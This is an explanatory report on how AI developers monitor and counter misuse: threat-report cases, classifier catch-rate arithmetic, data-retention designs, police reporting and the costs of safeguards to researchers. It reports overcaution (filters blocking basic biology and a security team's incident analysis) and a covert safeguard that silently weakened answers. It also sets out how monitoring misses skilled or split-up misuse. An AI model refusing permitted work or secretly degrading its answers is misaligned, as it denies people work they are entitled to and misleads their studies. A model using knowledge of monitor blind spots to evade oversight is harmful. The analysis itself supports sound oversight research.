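Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It includes five cases in which working scientists used Claude for research that could support biological weapons development. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists meant harm. All of them had got around the company's ban on use from certain countries.

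| Research | What the classifiers did | How long the use lasted | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing how chikungunya virus spreads and evades immunity | Blocked the request in May 2026, which led to an investigation | Not stated; the operator returned within days of a ban | Banned accounts, told authorities and other developers |
| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models | Several weeks | Banned the account |
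| How viruses related to smallpox evade immunity | Did not block it | About an hour for a whole grant application | Banned the account |
| A collection of venom molecules, with a system for optimising them | Mostly let it proceed | Not stated | Banned the account in May 2026 |
| Redesigning toxins for a national programme | Mostly let it proceed | Not stated, but it included quarterly reports | Banned the account in May 2026 |

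Anthropic blocked the accounts, as McPhillips reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, but in four of the five cases Claude had already helped with the research. The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude. Anthropic thinks this help made little difference because the models were weak and did mostly clerical work. The smallpox-related application is more troubling for a system that relies on later review, because Opus 5 wrote all of it in about an hour.

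Only the chikungunya case clearly began with a classifier's flag. Even in that case, the people behind the platform soon returned under new identities, some of its users still reached Claude through partners that kept no records, and the research continued with Claude's editorial help.

Anthropic designed that classifier to keep novices from making known weapons, so it doesn't regard the venom and toxin cases as classifier errors. These researchers were studying new compounds that might become painkillers or poisons. A developer could therefore report an excellent catch rate for its classifier while missing much of what a government would want to know about. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to the institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It concludes that classifiers aren't enough in this field and that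 developers also need to know who their users are and keep some record of what those users do.

Anthropic found its conventional weapons cases through internal investigations. One group in Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The safeguards blocked many but not all of its requests, and the group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, before Anthropic banned the accounts. By then the group had built simulation tools that could run without Claude. In another case, criminals used a stolen API key for roughly three weeks to attack further organisations.

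Anthropic found no misuse of its Fable or Mythos models in this period, apart from one distillation case. The safeguards may be the reason, but Fable 5 had been available for only about two months by the end of August, and attackers could choose cheaper models with fewer safeguards. The finding also excludes any misuse that Anthropic didn't notice.

### What OpenAI and Google found

OpenAI caught some misuse partly because the users were careless. In October 2026 the company banned accounts behind a Russian influence campaign in Latin America. KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that the operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports on their work for their superiors. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, said this shortcut helped get them caught. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes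 accounts from China whose users asked ChatGPT to polish similar reports, which revealed the operators' security precautions.

OpenAI also banned accounts behind an Iranian campaign that placed articles by invented journalists in real news outlets. According to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*, nearly 100 of these articles appeared over about 15 months, between July 2025 and October 2026. OpenAI did not disclose how many accounts were involved in either campaign. It also couldn't confirm everything the Russians had written, since they had asked the model to find events for which they could falsely take credit. Logs are much better evidence of what someone asked a model to do than of what happened afterwards.

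Google also learns about misuse by investigating break-ins at other organisations. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes state-backed groups using Gemini to look for software flaws and to develop tools for hiding their traffic. Google disables accounts in response, but it doesn't say how long most of these operations lasted.

Google discovered one case of misuse from the code of criminals who were planning a mass attack using a previously unknown flaw in a popular tool for managing computer systems. The style of the code led Google to conclude with high confidence that an AI model had helped find and exploit the flaw, but it did not think the model was Gemini. Google worked with the tool's maker and may have stopped the attack. It named no other model. The criminals may have used a hosted model whose developer missed them, or a downloaded model that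 nobody was monitoring.

### The missing denominator

To judge monitoring, one would need to know its catch rate:

catch rate = serious misuse caught ÷ (serious misuse caught + serious misuse missed)

Threat reports give examples of misuse that developers caught but don't show how much they missed. A company that describes 20 cases may have caught 20 out of 21 or 20 out of 2,000. If it describes 40 the next year, misuse may have doubled, detection may have improved, or the company may have decided to publish more.

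The cases that developers catch aren't a random sample of misuse. Anthropic thinks that openly malicious requests often come from unsophisticated users, because skilled ones make their work look harmless. If so, published cases will include too many careless users. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) says that attackers may use different models at different stages of an operation. Each developer may then see only a harmless-looking part of a serious attack and lack the evidence to recognize it.

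No leading developer appears to publish the share of misuse that its monitoring misses in live use. In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5's safeguards missed three of the 410 hacking runs described earlier (0.7%), but those runs came from a standard benchmark, not from people trying to avoid detection. In Anthropic's broader test of single harmful requests, covering 16 policy areas and seven languages, about 3% of Fable 5's API responses failed to avoid the harm. Threat reports from OpenAI and Google describe cases of misuse but don't give the share that went undetected.

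### Why most flags are false

Serious misuse is rare, so even an accurate classifier mostly flags harmless conversations. Suppose 100 of 10 million conversations with a model are malicious. A classifier that catches 95% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest will flag 95 malicious conversations and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of its flags are correct.

In general, if *p* is the share of conversations that are malicious, *c* the share of those that the classifier catches, and *f* the share of harmless conversations that it wrongly flags:

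share of flags that are real = *cp* ÷ (*cp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

With *p* at one in 100,000, the share of flags that are real depends heavily on the false positive rate, *f*. Raising the catch rate from 95% to 100% would add only five real flags. Cutting *f* by a factor of ten would remove about 9,000 false flags, and nearly 9% of the remaining flags would be real.

If every conversation came from a different person, a developer that banned everyone the classifier flagged would ban about 105 innocent users for each guilty one. Having staff read all 10,095 flagged conversations would also be expensive, because at ten minutes each they would take one person about 42 working weeks. So developers need a second, more careful review, perhaps by a stronger AI model, with people reading only what remains. In the table, the second review keeps 90% of the real cases and 1% of the false ones.

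| Stage | Malicious conversations | Harmless conversations | Share that are malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 100 | 9,999,900 | 0.001% |
| Flagged by the classifier | 95 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Kept after the second review | about 86 | about 100 | 46% |

People can read 186 conversations with care, but the second review has lost nine or ten real cases and could not recover the five that the classifier missed. The assumed 1% is also optimistic, because the harmless conversations that reach this stage are the ones that most resemble misuse. A reviewer who sees only the same text may well make the same mistake, and usually needs new information to do better, such as the account's earlier requests or evidence of the user's job.

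Developers can accept many more false positives when blocking requests than when investigating users, because a wrongly blocked user may still get an answer from a fallback model. At Fable 5's launch rate of just under 5% of sessions, up to 500,000 of every 10 million sessions would be flagged, far more than anyone could investigate. Some wrongful blocks still do harm. According to CBS News, safeguards on Claude models misclassified part of Hugging Face's investigation into a break-in at the company as an attempted exploit.

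### What would settle the question

A developer can't measure its miss rate just by checking a random sample of unflagged conversations. In the example, five malicious conversations remain among almost 10 million. A sample of 100,000 would have only about a 5% chance of including one, and a reviewer might not recognise it as malicious.

Blind test cases avoid this problem because the testers know in advance which cases should be caught. They would imitate serious misuse from ordinary-looking accounts without telling the monitoring staff which accounts were theirs. Unlike a contest to get past a classifier, this would test the whole system, including later searches of stored records and human reviewers' decisions. The main weakness is that testers may not behave like real attackers. Cases based on past campaigns would help, but they would be a weaker test for new kinds of misuse.

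Developers could then publish separate miss rates for each kind of harm and level of skill. A single overall rate would be of little use, because it could combine excellent detection of clumsy fraud with poor detection of misuse by skilled biologists. It would also help to publish the usual time from the first harmful request to a ban, since a monitor that caught every espionage campaign after a month would have a perfect catch rate but still let attackers steal a lot of data. Broad rates would give attackers little practical help in finding weak spots, though developers would have reason to withhold details of what got through.

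The most realistic evidence would come from checking known attacks against developers' logs. When police or a security company discovered that an attacker had used a model, they would ask the developer whether it had already flagged the activity. If outsiders traced 50 attacks to a model and the developer had already flagged 30 of them, the developer's estimated catch rate would be 60%. This estimate would be too high if careless attackers are easier for both outsiders and the developer to catch, but it would include real misuse that the developer had missed.

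The security company ESET was the first to identify PROMPTSPY, Android malware that sends requests to Google's Gemini. Google later disabled the assets behind it. In its account, Google doesn't say whether its own monitoring had noticed those requests before ESET found the malware.

Checks like this have to happen quickly, before the developer deletes its records. Anthropic normally deletes unflagged records of its Covered Models after 30 days, but investigators may take months to discover a break-in. By then the developer will usually have deleted the records of any misuse it missed, though it may still have records of the misuse it caught.

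## Who stores and reads customers' records

Keeping records longer would help a developer find misuse it had missed, but many business customers don't want the developer to keep any. A bank, hospital or law firm has often promised its own clients that it will control who holds their information, and a prompt may contain a patient's notes or the terms of an unannounced merger.

Such customers told Anthropic that adding another company to those they trust with their data takes a lot of work. They have to tell all their own clients, rewrite contracts and satisfy internal rules on storage and auditing. Some must also follow rules about who may see certain material, such as privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports.

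Developers still have a good reason to want the records. Axios quotes an example that Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then asks in a later one about remote access or which security tools can detect it. Each conversation could be ordinary research, but together they may be preparation for an attack.

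### The dispute over 30 days

When Anthropic ended zero data retention (ZDR) for its strongest models in June 2026, customers complained on social media, according to Metz in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*. In a risk report that August, Anthropic predicted that the policy would be unpopular and would "pose real risks to our business success," especially if competitors didn't do the same.

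Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* argues that regulated businesses objected only to who would do the review, not to review itself. When OpenAI previewed its own system in August, it criticised recent requirements to let a provider keep sensitive content, but did not name Anthropic. The Wall Street Journal took this as an attempt to win Anthropic's unhappy customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

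Under its original rule, Anthropic let only a few approved reviewers read customers' records, logged the reviewers' access in a tamper-proof form, and normally deleted unflagged records after 30 days. According to Anthropic, eligible organisations could also manage the encryption keys themselves and get audit logs of access to their data.

These are sensible protections against a curious or careless employee, but customers still had to trust Anthropic, which chose the reviewers and decided which flags justified a review. Because most flags are false, the exception for flagged records meant that some of the records Anthropic kept longest and was most likely to read would have been harmless. Knowing who read a document also does little to help a law firm that can't show it to outsiders.

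Help Net Security also notes that Anthropic argued for keeping data "for a meaningful period of time" without explaining why that should be 30 days. The length of the period can affect whether a developer connects separate signs of misuse. Suppose an attacker makes 20 related requests, one every six days, and each has an independent 10% chance of giving a weak sign of misuse. The developer investigates only if it has records of two such signs at the same time.

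| How long the developer keeps records | Chance that it investigates |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 0% |
| 7 days | 16% |
| 30 days | 39% |
| 90 days | 59% |
| The whole campaign, almost four months | 61% |

Keeping records for 30 days gives the developer about two thirds of the benefit of keeping everything, and 90 days gives nearly all of it. If the attacker made all 20 requests within a month, the 30-day rule would work as well as any longer one. So the best period depends on how quickly attackers make their requests, and 30 days is a compromise rather than a technical requirement.

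### Two designs for records that the developer can't read

OpenAI's Private Safety Processing and Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards are both meant to keep customers' records without the developer holding them. OpenAI began rolling out its system in September, according to *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026). Anthropic opened a public beta on 23 November. Abdullahi reports in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* that Bridgewater, Salesforce and Stripe had tried it in private testing.

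| | Private Safety Processing (OpenAI) | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
| Where the data sits | Storage the customer controls; OpenAI's own storage in a variant called Private Retention | The customer's own cloud account |
| Who holds the keys | The customer | The customer |
| What the developer learns from a flag | The category and severity | That there is an alert, plus some metadata, but no prompts or answers |
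| Who reviews the flag | The customer's staff, who see the full alert | The customer's security team, which reports back to Anthropic |
| Who can act | OpenAI can take action against the account; the customer can investigate and appeal | The customer decides how to respond; Anthropic can still enforce its usage policy |
| Rollout so far | Previewed in August, in use since September | Announced in September, in public beta for eligible customers since November |

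In August the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia, quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), said the companies disagreed about evidence. He said Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to keep the case records and the developer to keep only the alert. Anthropic has since adopted OpenAI's position on this point.

Jon Turow, who runs safeguards for Anthropic's most advanced models, told Metz that the cloud service occasionally runs 15-minute scans of the stored data using Anthropic's software. If the software finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a "Safety Case" listing the type of harm, the status of the case and the identifiers of the flagged conversations. The customer can feed these into its existing security tools.

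The stored records may include prompts, answers and the model's reasoning, but in a protected format that the customer's staff can't read directly, according to Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026). A security team may therefore need its own copy of a conversation to judge the flag. On Anthropic's platform, the system covers requests sent through the main API for conversations, but it doesn't automatically extend to uploaded files, batch job results or sessions of Anthropic-hosted agents.

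Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, and Turow expects the extra storage bill to be immaterial. Staff time could cost much more, because the customer now has to sort the false positives from the real cases. Gogia made the same point about OpenAI's design, which he thinks shifts the work of investigating to the customer. A large bank already employs people who are trained and cleared for this work, but alerts are of little use to a small company that has nobody to read them.

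### OpenAI's white paper

OpenAI has published the technical white paper on Private Safety Processing that it promised for September, and by November its developer documentation was referring customers to the paper's Appendix A for more about Private Retention. Under that variant, OpenAI can notify a customer in writing that a particular model no longer qualifies for ZDR. It then keeps the customer's content in encrypted logs on infrastructure it manages. Nobody at OpenAI may review these logs unless the law requires it. For at least some services, automated systems examine the logs, which consist of flagged content and a sample of other requests.

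This makes OpenAI's promise weaker than its August announcement suggested. A customer approved for ZDR today could lose it for a later model, though it would still have more protection from human readers than under Anthropic's original rule. In August, The Next Web pointed out that outsiders couldn't check OpenAI's central claim that the system finds patterns across interactions without anyone at OpenAI reading them. A paper by OpenAI can explain how the system is meant to work, but customers need other evidence that it does.

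Even when staff can't read customers' text, the company's computers still handle it. The model has to process each prompt to answer it, and the monitoring software has to examine the records to find misuse. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* argues that anyone sending private data to an AI service deserves to know where the company stores it, how long it keeps it and what it will do with it. Customer-held storage mostly addresses where the data is stored.

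OpenAI is trying to close part of this gap with Private Inference, which it began testing with a small group of businesses in late November. The system keeps prompts and answers encrypted while isolated hardware processes them, so in theory even OpenAI's engineers can't see them (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*). OpenAI hasn't set a date for general release.

### If the customer is the attacker

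An honest company that reviews its own flags has more control and probably gets better results. If a thief steals a bank's login, the bank wants to catch the thief, and it knows far better than Anthropic what its employees should be doing. The same reasoning applies to most rogue employees. But if a criminal group sets up a company to buy access, the person who receives the alert may be the person who caused it. The alert could then warn that person to stop or to try something less obvious.

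OpenAI responds that it also gets a signal and can decide on enforcement without waiting for the customer. If it suspects severe harm, it can end the customer's zero data retention (ZDR) and have staff read flagged content. It must give written notice first, which an honest customer deserves but which would give a dishonest one time to leave.

Anthropic similarly answers that it receives an alert at the same time as the customer, and that its real-time classifiers work regardless of who stores the records. It also restricts the system to eligible organisations, so a criminal group would have to pass as one to get access. But Anthropic relies on the customer's security team to report what the flagged conversations contain, and can't check that report against the conversations.

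Suppose a bank testing its own defences and a front company attacking someone else's both trigger alerts for severe hacking activity. The developer sees the same category and severity for each, and both customers say the work was authorised. The developer can look at each customer's history, ask for documents or have its software examine the records again, but its staff can't read the conversations, as they would with ordinary logs. Banning both would lose the developer a legitimate customer and deprive the bank of a useful tool, while trusting both would let the attack continue.

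A customer that controls the storage could presumably also delete records or withdraw the key. The developer might notice the missing records and cut off the customer's access, but it wouldn't learn what they had contained.

OpenAI lets customers share the relevant content when they appeal a decision, so a wrongly accused customer may have to give up some privacy to clear its name. Sai Deep Tetali leads the OpenAI team that builds this kind of infrastructure. Tetali's summary of a conference talk, *Improving Safety with Privacy*, lists appeals and incidents among the challenges that such designs raise.

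The chikungunya case provides some evidence about customers that stand between the developer and the real user. People whom Anthropic had banned kept reaching Claude through partners that held no records. Both new designs would have been an improvement, because automated systems could at least have searched for patterns. The designs work best when the customer is a victim of the misuse or a responsible employer. The case for letting the developer read flagged records is much stronger when nobody outside the developer has vetted the customer.

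### Ordinary users

People who pay for their own Claude or ChatGPT subscription get none of this. Neither the June rule nor the later concessions to business change anything on Anthropic's consumer plans, and OpenAI doesn't offer ZDR on its Free, Go, Plus or Pro plans. Faisal adds that OpenAI trains on consumer conversations unless the user opts out, but on business customers' data only if they agree.

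A safety argument supports treating individuals and companies differently. Opening a personal account under a false name is easier than getting a company approved, and an individual has no security department to receive the alerts. If the alerts went to the account holder instead, an attacker would normally be reviewing their own flags.

But bargaining power also seems to explain a lot. Anthropic consulted more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. These customers could refuse to buy the model. A person asking Claude about a medical diagnosis has as good a claim to privacy as a hospital asking about the same patient, but much less influence. Without changing the monitoring, developers could at least offer consumers the first part of the original business rule, which keeps staff out of unflagged conversations and records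 every exception.

### When to tell the police

A developer that finds a dangerous user also has to decide whether to tell anyone. US law requires OpenAI to report apparent child sexual abuse material, and the company keeps flagged images for manual review even if the customer has zero data retention (ZDR). But OpenAI has had to rely mostly on its own judgement about whether to report threats of violence.

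In June 2025, OpenAI banned a ChatGPT account that its systems had flagged for content about violence. It considered telling the Canadian police but decided the account didn't show a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm. In February 2026, the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. After the attack, OpenAI contacted the police and found that the shooter had opened a second account. It said it would have reported the first account under its revised rules.

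The monitoring worked on at least the first account, and people reviewed what it found. OpenAI then banned the account, the one step entirely within its power, but this ended its ability to monitor the account without making anyone safer. Police had previously visited the shooter's home over mental health concerns. An officer who knew about both the visits and the conversations might have judged the risk differently from someone who knew about only one.

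If developers reported everyone who writes about violence, they would report novelists and frightened or angry people who will never hurt anyone. A report can bring armed officers to an innocent person's door, and people who expect one may stop asking for help. Suppose reviewers find 1,000 alarming accounts in a year, and five of the owners will attack someone. Reporting all the owners would give the police 199 harmless people for each attacker. A stricter rule that picks out 50 owners, including two of the attackers, would reduce that to 24 harmless people for each attacker but miss the other three attackers.

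The imminence requirement looks like the weaker part of OpenAI's old reporting test. About eight months passed between the ban and the shooting, so requiring an attack to be imminent would have ruled out reporting a plan when police had the most time to act. A credible threat against a particular person or place seems a better reason to report than a guess about when an attack will happen.

The new business designs would make such decisions harder. After the 2025 espionage campaign, Anthropic could warn affected organisations and work with the authorities because it knew what the group had been doing. If a similar campaign ran through a customer using Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, Anthropic would receive an alert and some metadata, which probably wouldn't identify the victims. The customer would have to warn them, and might hesitate if the attack had come from its own account.

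## What restrictions cost researchers

Restrictions on a dangerous model can hinder legitimate research. Some scientists can't use the model at all, and its safeguards block others from doing harmless work. A study suffers most when the developer weakens the model's answers without saying so, because the researcher may unknowingly publish flawed results.

### Working without the strongest model

Outsiders can't check a published test score if they can't use the tested model. Anthropic's system card for its June 2026 models gives scores for Mythos 5 but not Fable 5 on many tests, including ones in research mathematics and biology. In the Interconnects essay *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, the open-model researcher Nathan Lambert warned that the public might not get the advertised scores because the safeguards would send some prompts to Opus 4.8.

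For a few tests, Anthropic published enough figures to show what the safeguards cost.

| Test | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (real programming problems) | 80.3% | 80% | 69.2% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 88.0% | 84.3% | 82.7% |
| BioMysteryBench, hard questions (biology) | 46.1% | Not reported | 40% |
| ProgramBench (rebuilding a program from its compiled version and manual) | 84–93% | Not reported | 79–88% |

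Programmers using Fable 5 lost almost nothing on SWE-bench Pro. Anthropic gave no separate Fable score for ProgramBench because its cybersecurity classifiers block that kind of task. A biologist limited to Opus 4.8 lost a modest amount, about six points, on the hard biology questions. But that test may leave out the work where Mythos 5 is furthest ahead, which is also the work Anthropic has most reason to restrict.

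The share of work handed to a weaker model can understate how much a researcher loses. On Terminal-Bench, the safeguards interrupted 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts and handed the rest of the task to Opus, yet Fable 5 lost 70% of Mythos 5's lead over Opus. If the uninterrupted attempts matched Mythos 5's, the interrupted ones must have scored about 18 points lower. The blocked tasks may have been those where the stronger model helped most, or switching models partway through may have hurt performance. Some of the gap may also be chance.

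### Fable 5's biology filter

The broad biology filter that Anthropic launched with Fable 5 sometimes caught basic biology questions. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to the weaker model the day after launch, although it soon got a normal answer. According to Silicon Canals, the filter also caught questions about mitochondria, mRNA vaccines, prions and the basic mechanisms of cancer.

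A researcher at the Institute for Disease Modeling, part of the Gates Foundation, found that the filter fired at the start of new coding sessions, even when the only message was "Hello." The classifiers also read files and memory, which may have set it off instead of the greeting. If so, careful wording would do little to help someone who works on infectious disease avoid the filter.

Anthropic had expected complaints. It says the alternative was to withhold the model from everyone for weeks or months while it improved the safeguards. It also gives examples of medical research that involves dangerous material. Scientists making a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom.

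In early August, Anthropic replaced the classifier. It rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and trained a new version. In its own testing, the company found about 85% fewer biology-related fallbacks across its products. Students, doctors and patients asking about lab results should have noticed a big improvement.

In the announcement, Anthropic doesn't say how many harmful requests the new filter misses, only that it checked that the filter would still "generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research. For example, if the old filter caught 99 of every 100 harmful requests and the new one catches 95, the number missed would have risen from one to five, but harmful requests are so rare that the 85% figure would look the same.

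The average also doesn't show which users benefited. The August filter still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic said Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Suppose that 100 out of every 1,000 fallbacks had come from professionals doing such work. After the update, total fallbacks would have fallen by 85% to 150, still including 100 from these professionals.

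Anthropic's count of false positives doesn't measure this loss well. Anthropic defines a false positive as a flag on content outside the topics it means to block. A vaccine researcher's honest question about virology is inside those topics, so blocking it counts as the filter working correctly, and the company can reduce its false positive rate without helping that researcher.

### The hidden safeguard on AI research

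Users got a notice when Fable 5's biology filter fired, but Anthropic's original safeguard on AI development would have given them none. The safeguard, which the company described on page 13 of a 319-page system card, covered work such as building the systems that prepare training data, spreading a training run across many computers, or designing AI chips.

Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the original text, which Anthropic has since replaced. That text lists three ways to weaken Fable 5's answers: changing the prompt, steering the model's activations while it runs, and adjusting a small number of its parameters. Willison believed this was the first time Anthropic had announced silent interventions of this kind.

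Anthropic expected the affected 0.03% of traffic to be concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations each sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would have affected roughly 30% of their requests or more. AI companies probably send more than average, which would lower the share, but a small research group among those affected could still have encountered the safeguard regularly.

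Researchers objected within hours, and Goldman (2026) collected their responses in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Lambert called the loss of access "appalling" and the company "anti-science." Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called it "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, said Anthropic would still use its best model for its own AI research while sabotaging other people's.

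Behnam Neyshabur, who once co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, complained that people using AI to fight cancer or Alzheimer's disease would get worse help with the AI part of their work. He probably overstated how widely the safeguard applied, since it was aimed at the largest training projects. But if it caught a medical researcher's request by mistake, the researcher would have had no way to find out.

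Anthropic apologized on 10 June, the day after launch, saying it had "made the wrong tradeoff." It warned that the visible fallback it was adopting instead might produce more false positives while it refined the classifiers. It revised the system card on 11 June and included a note on what had changed.

Despite criticising the secrecy, thezvi thinks Anthropic had legitimate reasons, including commercial ones, for not wanting rivals to build models with Fable. Howard's objection applies just as much to the visible version of the restrictions, because outsiders still can't use Fable 5 for some of the AI research that Anthropic does with the same underlying model.

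Lambert welcomed the change but said it did not fully restore trust. The remaining distrust is understandable, because although Anthropic disclosed this safeguard, ordinary users of a hosted model have almost no chance of discovering a similar one on their own.

### How a hidden change spoils a study

Suppose a university tests a model on 200 programming tasks, 40 of which involve training AI systems. The model would normally solve 80% of each kind, and a rival model solves 75% overall. If a hidden safeguard cuts the first model's success on the 40 AI tasks to 40%, its total score falls to 72%, below the rival's.

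| Safeguard on the 40 AI tasks | What the university can report | Apparent winner |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% on all 200 tasks | The model |
| Visible block | 80% on 160 tasks, with 40 blocked | The model on the 160; unknown on the 40 |
| Hidden weakening | 72% on all 200 tasks | The rival |

When the block is visible, the university can report that 40 tasks are missing from its results. It can also exclude those tasks for both models and compare the rest. The hidden safeguard leads it to publish a wrong number that it has no reason to doubt.

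Hidden safeguards can distort an experiment even if it uses only one model. Suppose a researcher finds a way of writing instructions that raises the model's success rate on a task from 60% to 70%. The new instructions mention large training runs, which triggers a hidden safeguard in half of the attempts and cuts the success rate in those to 30%. The researcher measures 50% overall, concludes that the useful method is harmful and drops it. Repeating the experiment would make the researcher more confident in the wrong conclusion.

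Repeating the study later might not expose the mistake either. Anthropic planned to keep refining how it detected AI development requests, so the same prompts could have given different results a month later under the same model name. Someone comparing the two sets of results might think the model had improved or the original researchers had been careless.

The interventions could also have affected more than Anthropic intended. According to the original system card text quoted by thezvi, the company expected the launched version to change little except the model's usefulness for building leading AI models. But early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures.

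Understanding AI notes that critics feared harm to academic benchmarking and public-interest AI research. The most worrying case is a test of how well a model can do AI research, since governments and safety researchers want to know how close AI is to speeding up its own development. A safeguard that secretly weakens that ability would make the model seem less dangerous than it is. Anthropic could test the unrestricted version, but independent researchers relying on Fable 5 would have underestimated the model.

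### Security work and Hugging Face

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, found in July 2026 that safeguards can block people investigating an attack. After a break-in, its staff wanted to use AI to reconstruct the intruder's actions from more than 17,000 recorded events. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says they first tried leading closed models. The records were full of real attack commands and exploit code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests.

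The company did not name those models at first. Fortune (2026) reported later in the month that they were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which had refused a large part of the work. Opus is the model Fable falls back to, so falling back to it did not solve the problem.

The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. The team finished the analysis in hours and says this work would usually take days. Neither the attacker's data nor the stolen credentials mentioned in it left the team's systems.

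Hugging Face says the experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advises other defenders to choose and check a capable model that they can run themselves before they need one. They could also apply for a trusted access programme in advance, since even a two-day review is too slow during an attack. Hugging Face was unusually well prepared to run an open model because AI models are its business. A hospital or a small firm might have neither the hardware nor staff who know how to set up a model.

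Other defenders have similar complaints. An editorial in The Batch's *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack* mentions a second team that had a similar problem. When Fable 5 launched, Protos' *Anthropic’s new model refuses to find smart contract vulnerabilities* quoted developers who couldn't use the model to check smart contracts, the programs that control money on a blockchain. One of them, the security expert Taylor Monahan, said the model "changes nothing for your average security person."

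SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, argued that there is no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese ones handle without trouble. Sacks cited a single developer's claim that Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical security bugs after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused. Willison (2026) considers the Hugging Face case the strongest evidence yet that unequal access to models is making software harder to secure.

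They have a good point about reading attack logs, since GLM-5.2 could already do the job, but a weaker one about writing new exploits.

### A safe harbour for independent testers

Restrictions also cause problems for people who test a model's safeguards, because their work looks like misuse. To find out whether a model will help with a biological weapon, a tester has to ask it for that help. The developer's monitoring may flag the account, and the terms of service may allow the developer to ban or even sue the tester.

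Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed a remedy in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). ("Red teaming" means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) Under a legal safe harbour, the developer promises not to sue people who test its models in good faith and follow agreed rules for reporting what they find. Under a technical safe harbour, it also promises not to suspend their accounts for this work. Developers could let independent bodies such as universities decide who qualifies, so that a company can't protect only friendly researchers. Alternatively, they could give suspended researchers a fair way to appeal.

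A developer's promise not to sue researchers is of limited use without a promise not to suspend their accounts, because a researcher who loses access halfway through a study can't finish it. The risk of suspension may also deter people who need the same account for their ordinary work.

*In-House AI Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, proposes that testers report flaws on a standard form and that developers run disclosure programmes that accept many kinds of flaw and protect the people who report them. It also proposes a shared system for passing on reports, because a weakness in one company's model often exists in other companies' models. At present a tester may have to find the right contact at each company, and the companies the tester doesn't reach stay exposed.

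Developers have adopted parts of these proposals. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety after seeing an early draft of the 2024 paper. Anthropic pays people who find ways around its safeguards and invites outside organisations to attack those safeguards before a launch. But invitations mostly help the people a company selects, and no leading developer seems to let an outside body decide which testers keep their accounts.

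One objection is that attackers will claim to be testers. Asking people to register before they start and report what they find would deter some attackers, though a patient one could do both. This risk is serious in biology, where a successful test may produce dangerous information whatever the tester's motives. Strict vetting is therefore easier to justify there than in tests for bias or bad medical advice.

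A safe harbour also doesn't exempt researchers from classifiers. It would protect a biologist's account, but Fable 5 would still send the biologist's questions to Opus. It wouldn't have helped with the hidden safeguard either, whose effects a tester could have measured without realising what caused them.

### Later fixes and missing counts

Anthropic has narrowed its safeguards since the summer. With Fable 5.1 in September, it reported 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity. Part of the drop came from a new policy that lets people use the model to find software flaws, though not to write exploits for them. The policy should help the smart contract auditors, but it also means the 60% figure doesn't show how much better the classifier got at telling defenders from attackers.

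For biologists, the main remedy is a trusted access programme. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* also offered researchers credits of up to $50,000 per project, but neither these credits nor the company's cheap subscriptions lift the biology safeguards. Some biologists also pay for refused requests, because by the autumn Anthropic was charging for those that its biology and AI development classifiers blocked before the model had answered. It did not charge for the same kind of block in cybersecurity. Anthropic says it chose to charge for the categories with the fewest false positives, but its definition of a false positive excludes blocks on a virologist's legitimate questions.

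Nobody seems to have published a survey or count of the researchers affected. The accounts of blocked work come from people who complained in public, many of them well known. Anthropic's figures count sessions, requests or traffic rather than people, and one laboratory can produce thousands of requests. The figures also leave out researchers who have given up on the model. If half the biologists stopped using Fable 5 because it kept blocking them, the share of sessions with a fallback would go down and the safeguards would look better.

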